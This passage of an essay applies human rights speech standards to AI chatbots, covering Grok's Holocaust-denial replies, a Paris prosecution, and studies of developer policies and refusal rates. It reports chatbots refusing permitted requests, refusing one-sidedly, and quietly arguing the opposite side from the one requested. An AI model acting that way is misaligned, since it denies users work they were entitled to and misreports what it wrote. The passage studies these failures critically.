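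The majority's evidence shows that antisemitism was rising, but not that removing Holocaust denial reduces it. Research for the Board found much less use of terms such as "Holohoax" after the ban. But it also found users replacing vowels with symbols or conveying the same message through cartoons, so part of the decline may come from users disguising their denial. A post with fewer than 500 views can hardly have had the "direct and immediate connection" to a threat that the majority attributed to denial as a whole.

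Still, the ban restricts users little. They can discuss every aspect of the Holocaust, including the claims of deniers, but they can't present a falsehood about murdered people as fact. The minority's request for candour also seems right, since Meta can openly defend the ban as a stricter rule of its own.

### When the model itself denies the Holocaust

In November 2025, an X user asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi (The JC, 2025). Grok replied in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities for disinfecting against typhus with Zyklon B, and that the ventilation did not suit mass executions. The Nazis in fact used Zyklon B to kill people there. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* reports that the comments were still online that Wednesday and had a million views.

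Grok later posted that its reply was wrong and had been deleted, and cited the evidence that the gas chambers killed more than a million people. X posted no explanation alongside them, according to Newser's *France Has Beef With Musk's Grok Over Auschwitz Posts*.

Grok's false answer was mainly a failure of accuracy. Correcting it doesn't silence anyone, so the developer doesn't have to show that the answer would have incited anyone. The same applies to an invented battle or a wrong date, although a false claim about the gas chambers does much more harm and so deserves more testing.

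Accuracy sometimes requires contradicting official findings, though. Faurisson pointed out that Soviet investigators had claimed four million deaths at Auschwitz, and that Nuremberg prosecutors had blamed Germany for the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn. Historians have since reduced the Auschwitz figure to about a million and established that the Soviets carried out the Katyn killings. Neither correction supports his conclusion, since the estimate of six million Jewish victims does not depend on the Soviet figure. A model that treated every claim made at Nuremberg as true would get Katyn wrong. Models should explain both corrections and why deniers cite them.

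There is little public evidence of how often models make such mistakes. Newser also reports that the Associated Press put questions about Auschwitz to Grok later that week and found that its answers appeared accurate, but a spot check just after a scandal is weak evidence of the error rate. A better test would ask the same thing in several languages and in both neutral and loaded terms. The Board's researchers found that neutral searches on Meta's platforms returned credible results while more loaded terms led to denial, and a model could easily have the same weakness. For example, it might answer "what happened at Auschwitz?" well but not "what are they hiding about Auschwitz?" Developers should publish the results for each version.

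### The Paris investigation

French prosecutors added Grok's statements to an investigation of X that they had opened in January 2025 over its algorithms. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came.

On 7 May, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images and contesting crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that precedes any trial. In late August, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, a senior Paris prosecutor, was still calling for this in Musk's case. Hendrix (2026)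 records in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that X denies any wrongdoing and that Musk called the February search a political attack.

If the denial charge reaches a court, the case will test the part of the Gayssot Act that worried the Committee's members in 1996. They accepted Faurisson's conviction because he had accused Jews of fabrication. Grok's sentence about ventilation, as quoted in news reports, is closer to bare denial. According to Evatt and Kretzmer, the Act also applies regardless of the author's intent, which they considered disproportionate. Ignoring intent makes the Act easier to apply to text that no person meant to write than incitement law, which was already hard to apply to Grok's posts about Hitler in July 2025.

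The court would also have to decide who did the denying. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Grok of enabling hate speech and sexualised images, and that experts the prosecutors consulted believe safeguards could have prevented this. If the experts are right, that is good evidence of carelessness. It would support an order to test and repair the model much better than it would support convicting a manager of Holocaust denial. Such an order could also require X to show a correction to the people who saw the original reply, since deleting it did nothing for them.

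### Writing denial for a user

A request to write Holocaust denial is different because the user wants help expressing something. Under paragraph 49, a state could not ban the resulting text just because it is false, so a developer that refuses needs a reason other than falsity.

A user might ask a model for a persuasive leaflet that says the gas chambers never existed. To persuade anyone, the leaflet has to explain away the survivors' testimony, the camp records and the guards' confessions. It has to claim that somebody faked them, and it is unlikely to convince readers without suggesting who. The presumption that denial is antisemitic therefore works well for a whole leaflet, even if it is too strong for a single confused sentence. To protect the rights of others, the model can refuse to write the leaflet, and it should offer to go through the evidence instead.

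The model can write a leaflet claiming that the Earth is flat, because that claim is equally false but doesn't accuse an ethnic or religious group of anything. The relevant distinction is whether a false claim attacks a group, and a developer can apply it to other atrocities. Claiming that Armenians or Rwandan Tutsis invented their own genocide also means accusing a whole group of fraud. A state would have to consider the local history that mattered in *Perinçek*, but a company with users everywhere has little reason to treat the victims differently.

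Some disputed claims about a genocide are still open to argument. A law student may want an argument that a particular massacre was not legally genocide because the perpetrators lacked the required intent to destroy a group. The student can make that argument without denying any of the deaths, and the model should help.

### Explaining and quoting denial

Someone who has just seen the Squidward meme might ask a chatbot whether the chimneys at Auschwitz date from after the war. The model should answer that the museum did rebuild a chimney at the main camp, because the SS had dismantled the original during the war. It should add that the larger crematoria were at Birkenau, and that the SS blew them up before leaving. The meme presents a true detail without this context, so a refusal would leave the user with only the meme's version, and perhaps with the impression that there is something to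 hide.

Quoting deniers is often necessary. The Committee's decision in *Faurisson* reproduces his statements about the gas chambers at length, so a filter that blocked every sentence denying the Holocaust would block the decision too. A model should translate Faurisson's interview for a historian and explain to a student how the British writer David Irving misused documents.

By default, the model should therefore refuse to write Holocaust denial but help to explain it, although the same sentence may appear in both. Requests that fall between the two are harder, such as when a teacher wants a new example of denial for pupils to critique. As with fiction, the model should consider what someone would gain by removing the educational framing. If it sets out five common claims, each followed by the evidence against it, it meets the needs of the lesson while offering very little to a propagandist.

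Some teachers will reasonably object that pupils learn more from finding the errors themselves. The model could then put the answers on a separate sheet and keep the claims short. It could also use historical examples, which avoids creating new propaganda.

### Laws that protect an official history

Paragraph 49 is most useful against governments that protect their own reputation. In 2016, a Russian court fined Vladimir Luzgin for sharing an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both had invaded Poland that September, but the court relied on a law against denying facts established by the Nuremberg tribunal. The law's wording is similar to the Gayssot Act's, and the case illustrates Evatt and Kretzmer's fear that a state could turn history into "legislative dogma".

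Laws of this kind can also contradict each other. Some countries have punished people for denying the Armenian genocide, while Turkey has prosecuted people for affirming it. A model that followed both sets of laws would give contradictory accounts of the events of 1915 depending on the user's country.

These laws protect the state's reputation, while a narrow ban on antisemitic denial protects Jews. Article 19(3) lists the rights of others, including Jews, as a ground for restricting speech, but it does not list a state's reputation. General Comment No. 34 also says that governments should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. A developer can therefore refuse to write a tract accusing Jews of making up the gas chambers and still tell a user in Moscow that Germany and the Soviet Union both invaded Poland in 1939. Even if a binding order prevents the developer from answering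 in Russia, presenting the official version as true would be another failure of accuracy, and a deliberate one.

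## How do today's AI content policies compare with the standards?

Users can foresee a refusal only if the developer has published a rule that covers it. A ban on Holocaust denial is fairly easy to state, but most developers publish much vaguer rules. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates free expression, has compared such rules with Article 19 twice, in February 2024 and October 2025.

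### The 2024 assessment

In January 2024 the group collected the terms and usage policies of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Coral and AI21 Labs' chat. To assess legality, it used questions that Kaye had proposed for social media companies. By this test, a hate speech rule should state which groups it protects, what harm justifies it, which kinds of speech it covers, and whether it exempts anyone, such as journalists. None of the companies answered any of these questions precisely enough.

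The misinformation rules were no better. Only Cohere, which makes Coral, defined the term. Its definition singled out false claims about government policies and public figures, which could help a government enforce its own version of events.

The group also applied the Rabat factors and argued that the extent of the speech and the likelihood of harm are less of a concern for chatbots than for social media, so most limits on hate speech should apply where people publish text rather than where a model generates it. This argument assumed that only users who ask for hateful content receive it, but Grok's public replies about Hitler in July 2025 showed that this is not always true.

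The researchers then sent 28 requests on disputed subjects to each of five chatbots, leaving out Coral because its answers were unreliable. In 10 of the requests, they asked for the arguments that other people make for a position, and in the other 18 they asked for a Facebook post defending one. The chatbots refused about 41% of the 140 requests. They answered 94% of the requests for arguments but wrote only 39% of the requested posts, and Claude wrote none.

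Some refusals were one-sided. Four chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, and none wrote one against it. This is more troubling than the overall refusal rate, because a company can't explain it by saying its chatbot avoids the subject.

Written policy was also a poor guide to what ChatGPT would do. OpenAI's tool for checking whether a text complied with its policies flagged only one of the 28 requests, while ChatGPT refused eight.

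### The 2025 ranking

The second assessment, *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), ranked eight models by "free-speech culture". The researchers answered 27 questions about each model and its developer, then invited the companies to comment. The answers were worth up to 66 points, including 16 for the written rules and 16 for a test with 64 requests. The remaining points covered topics such as training, transparency and support for different languages.

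| Model | Overall score | Requests answered in 2025 | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | 65.2% | 100% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 73% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 91% | 46% |
| Llama 4 | 57.9% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 95% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 80% | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.9% | 53% | not tested |

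The models clearly refused less than in 2024, but the size of the change is uncertain because the researchers more than doubled the number of requests and tested through programming interfaces instead of the free websites they had used before. They sent each request once, in English, and looked only at the first answer.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered every request for arguments but still wrote only 68% and 58%, respectively, of the requested Facebook posts.

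The ranking deserves less weight than the test results. Only 1.6 points separate second place from fifth, which is less than the average question was worth. Grok's lead depends heavily on its 11 points for written rules, and it would have come fifth with OpenAI's four. No other company got more than seven points for rules. Grok apparently did so well because xAI had no rules on hate speech or disinformation for the researchers to criticise.

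The score is a reasonable measure of permissiveness, because a company that bans nothing leaves its users free. But it is weak evidence of whether a company protects other people's rights. Grok had produced output praising Hitler seven weeks before testing began, and the ranking was not designed to penalize that.

The assessment was generous to other companies too. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with considering necessity, largely because the companies had tried to reduce refusals. Meta, for example, reported that refusals on debated subjects had fallen from 7% to below 2% between two of its models. This reduction is welcome, but it doesn't show that refusal was the least restrictive effective measure in the remaining cases.

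As part of its advocacy, the group told the US Federal Trade Commission in July 2026 that a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy would violate the First Amendment. One of its researchers warns in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) that governments increasingly influence chatbots' political answers. An organisation with these aims will naturally look harder for excessive refusals than for harmful answers. But the group published its questionnaires and requests, so others can check its judgements.

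Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University criticise tests of this kind in their chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They argue that small sets of hand-picked requests can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Instead, they took 50 headlines from 30 news sites popular in the US, had AI models turn them into 264 questions, and asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no".

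None of the four models refused anything outright, but they sometimes argued the opposite side from the one requested, which a study that counted only open refusals would have missed. When asked for a social media post answering "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. GPT-4o also sorted the answers, including its own, and was right in 89% of the cases that people checked, so small differences between models mean little. Some reversals were fairly harmless, such as when a model would not argue that event organisers needn't put safety first.

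### What the developers' own rules say

The latest rules from OpenAI and Anthropic are both dated November 2026. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the rules of Google, Meta and xAI in May and June 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

| Company | Hate | Misinformation | Exceptions for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Bans "hate-based violence" without listing protected groups | No rule that uses the term, but bans on deceit and impersonation | Case-by-case approval for selected partners |
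| Anthropic, 2026 | Bans inciting hateful behaviour and promoting discrimination, and names eight protected attributes | Lists several kinds of misleading content | Disclosed parody, satire or fiction, in the rule on impersonation |
| Google, 2025 | Bans hate speech without defining it | Gives a broad description | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or a substantial public benefit |
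| Meta, 2025 | Gives some detail on the kinds of hateful content, but no closed list of groups | Bans it without defining it | None for particular users, such as journalists |
| xAI, 2025 | No rule | No specific rule, but tells users not to mislead people | Not applicable |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) leave unclear whether a user may request a text urging employers to sack Tamils. The request isn't for violence, but it might breach a separate ban on interfering with people's human rights. The policy also no longer mentions misinformation, which OpenAI still banned in 2025 without defining it. OpenAI probably made this change before the latest revisions, since *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) doesn't list it among them.

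Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dated 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), is more detailed. An earlier Anthropic hate speech rule protected people on the basis of race, religion, several other named traits or "any other identifying trait". The new policy drops that phrase but introduces its list of traits with "including", so the list may still be open-ended. The policy does not define "hateful behavior".

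Anthropic's disinformation rule is very broad because it bans misleading information about people and events without saying how much harm it must threaten. Read literally, the rule forbids a man from using Claude to write a fake dinner invitation that gets his wife to her surprise party. The policy's stated purpose is to prevent real-world harm, so Anthropic is unlikely to enforce the rule against him. But he has to rely on the company's judgment, and the legality condition exists to reduce that kind of discretion.

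Parts of Anthropic's policy refer to intent, such as a ban on conspiracy theories "meant to target" a group. Neither company's rule on hate mentions the other factors a court would consider under the Rabat Plan, such as local tensions, the speaker's influence or the likely audience.

Human rights have more influence on the companies' general statements than on their rules. Google and Meta have publicly committed to human rights standards. According to The Future of Free Speech, Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for its 2023 "constitution", a set of principles for guiding Claude. But in 2025 none of the eight companies explained which aim in Article 19(3) its speech rules served. OpenAI now comes fairly close to doing so, because it places its ban on hate-based violence under the statement that everyone has a right to safety and security.

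These documents also regulate users more than models. Anthropic says being blocked does not in itself mean a user has broken the policy. This is fair to the user, but it means someone can follow every published rule and still be refused.

### A leaflet against a mosque

A user asks a general chatbot for a sharp one-page leaflet against a new mosque on Mill Lane. The town votes in nine days on whether to sell council land for the mosque. The user adds that people need to "wake up to what's coming", which could refer to traffic, to a bad deal for taxpayers or to Muslims.

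Developers' rules on politics could determine whether the leaflet is allowed before anyone considers hatred. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which on an ordinary reading covers both this leaflet and one in favour of the mosque. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* confirms that the company used to ban campaigning too. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that it narrowed its restrictions in September 2025 to deceptive or disruptive uses. A blanket ban on campaigning is hard to justify as necessary, so the decision should depend on the leaflet's content.

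To meet the legality test, a developer that refused the leaflet as hateful would need a published rule that a resident could have understood in advance, and "hateful behavior" alone is too vague. To meet the legitimacy test, it could rely on Muslims' rights to worship, equal treatment and safety, but not on a wish to avoid offence or complaints. Necessity depends on what the leaflet would say and how dangerous it would be, which the Rabat factors help to judge.

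| Rabat factor | What the request shows | What the model cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A local vote about a mosque is nine days away | Whether someone attacked a Muslim family in the town last week |
| Speaker | The user opposes the mosque | Whether the user is a neighbour, a councillor or the leader of a far-right group |
| Intent | The user wants to win the vote | What "what's coming" means |
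| Content and form | The leaflet should be short and sharp | What the user will add before printing it |
| Extent | Voters in one town are the likely readers | How many copies the user will print, or whether the text will spread online |
| Likelihood | Readers can act on the leaflet lawfully, by voting | Whether some of them will attack the site or its supporters |

Nothing in the middle column comes close to the criminal threshold. The facts in the right-hand column could change the assessment, but assuming the worst about all of them would be unjustified. Unlike a court, the model writes the text and so largely controls its content and form. It can therefore make the leaflet much less dangerous even when the user's identity is unknown.

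A model that helped fully would write whatever seemed most likely to win votes. For some readers that might be an appeal to fear of Muslims, so the model could add claims about terrorism or crime that the user never requested. The company would then be responsible for those claims, which would be the worst part of the leaflet.

A refusal avoids that, but it denies the user nine days of campaigning help and protects Muslims very little, since an angry resident can write a cruder leaflet alone. Refusing would also be unfair if the same model helped the mosque's supporters. A developer could check for this by asking the model for both leaflets, as the 2024 researchers did when they requested posts on both sides of each dispute.

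The model could ask what the user's objections are. This takes one message, and the model needs local facts anyway. It works better than asking about motives, because a hostile user can easily lie about them and an honest one may resent the question.

The best basic response is to help without making dehumanising claims, and the model can also ask the question. It can write a blunt headline about selling public land, attack the council for holding the vote at short notice if the user says that happened, and leave blanks for the price and the number of parking spaces. It should tell the user that it wrote only about the sale and the building and made no claims about Muslims as people.

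One difficult line is "This town does not want a mosque". It is a political opinion and does not dehumanise anyone, but its purpose is to persuade voters to deny Muslims a building that they might allow Methodists. Article 20(2) covers incitement to discrimination only when it involves advocacy of hatred, and this line alone does not advocate hatred. The model shouldn't volunteer the line but could include it if asked. A developer with a clear published rule against promoting religious discrimination could reasonably have its model refuse that line and still write the rest.

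The user's next message may settle the doubt. If the user asks the model to compare Muslims to rats, the model should decline that part. If the user asks for the imam's address and a call to gather there on Friday night, the model should stop helping with the leaflet. If the user mentions that someone has just set fire to the site, the context is much more dangerous, so the model should avoid anything that could encourage another attack.

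### The case for a stricter rule

A defender of stricter rules would say that this solution is naive. People who don't want Muslims nearby have long known that complaints about parking sound better. A model that turns a hostile request into a reasonable leaflet makes the hostility more respectable, and probably more effective. If it does this for campaigns in hundreds of towns, Muslims may find it hard to build anywhere, even though no single leaflet incites anyone.

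The point about parking is good and should change what the model does. If the user has given no reason for opposing the mosque, the model shouldn't invent a traffic problem, because that would supply a pretext and possibly mislead voters. It should build the leaflet from the user's own objections, which is another reason to ask for them.

However, the argument does not justify a general refusal, which would also deny help to the neighbour whose street really is full of cars and the Muslim resident who thinks the council is charging the congregation too much. If the town rejects the sale for discriminatory reasons, a court may be able to examine those reasons, which a chatbot can't do.

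The argument about many towns resembles the majority's reasoning in *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* and needs similar evidence. A developer could look for that evidence in how often its model helps people oppose mosques and in what the leaflets say. The developer could also investigate an account that requests leaflets for 40 towns, and tighten the rule temporarily during riots.

A stricter developer might still refuse all campaign material about places of worship. It would have to publish the rule, apply it to churches and temples too, and refuse supporters as well as opponents. Such a rule would be fairer than a vague ban on hateful content, but it would probably fail the necessity test because the milder response is available.

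### What notice could mean for a refusal

If the model refuses the leaflet, it should at least tell the user that it has refused and why. Practice has improved somewhat since 2023. According to a Stanford index that The Future of Free Speech cites, only two of five chatbot companies, Google and Inflection, gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. By 2025, several companies explained refusals, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues.

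An explanation such as "I can't help with hateful content" gives the user little information. A useful notice would identify the part of the request that caused the problem, link to the published rule and offer what the model can still write. For the leaflet, it might say that the company's rules do not allow claims that Muslims are dangerous, and that the rest of the page is ready. The notice should also state whether the user broke a rule or only triggered a cautious filter, because some companies suspend accounts for violations.

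Users also need a notice when the model changes what they asked for without telling them. They would see at once if a leaflet against the mosque supported it instead, as happened with some posts in Greene and Shapiro's test, but they might never learn that the model had left out the strongest objection to the sale.

A model's explanation of its own refusal may be wrong, so the developer should write the notice to the user where it can. The developer knows the reason when a separate filter blocks an answer, but often doesn't when the refusal comes from training. When the reason is unknown, an honest notice would state that the model declined and that the developer has not identified a specific rule. The lack of an identified rule would also be a good reason to let the user appeal.

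### What appeal could mean

Most appeals that companies offer today concern accounts. OpenAI lets users appeal policy enforcement decisions they think are mistaken, but it mentions this in a passage about withholding access to its services. Anthropic invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers by email or with a thumbs-down button, but a report does not guarantee a new decision.

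A full human review of every disputed refusal would be impractical. If 300 million people used chatbots in a week and one in 10,000 appealed, reviewers would face 30,000 cases and have to read private conversations. For the leaflet, a decision after two weeks would come too late for the vote.

A quicker appeal could start in the chat, where the user explains the request and the model reconsiders. If it still refuses, the user could ask for a second opinion, which should arrive within minutes, from a separate model given the request and the published rule but not the first refusal. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so people should review a sample of these decisions, with the users' permission.

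Human review should come first where a mistake would harm the user most, such as a suspended account or a refusal shortly before a vote. A person also has to read the appeal. Meta let the user who reported the Squidward meme appeal, then closed the appeal automatically.

After a successful appeal, Meta can largely correct its mistake by restoring the deleted post. An AI developer has to do more, because if it only gives the user the leaflet its model wrongly refused to write, the model may refuse the next resident who asks for something similar. The developer should add the case to its tests, retrain the model if the mistake recurs, and publish an anonymised version of the case with the reasons for the decision. Over time, users would learn much more about the rule from these cases than from the words "hateful behavior".
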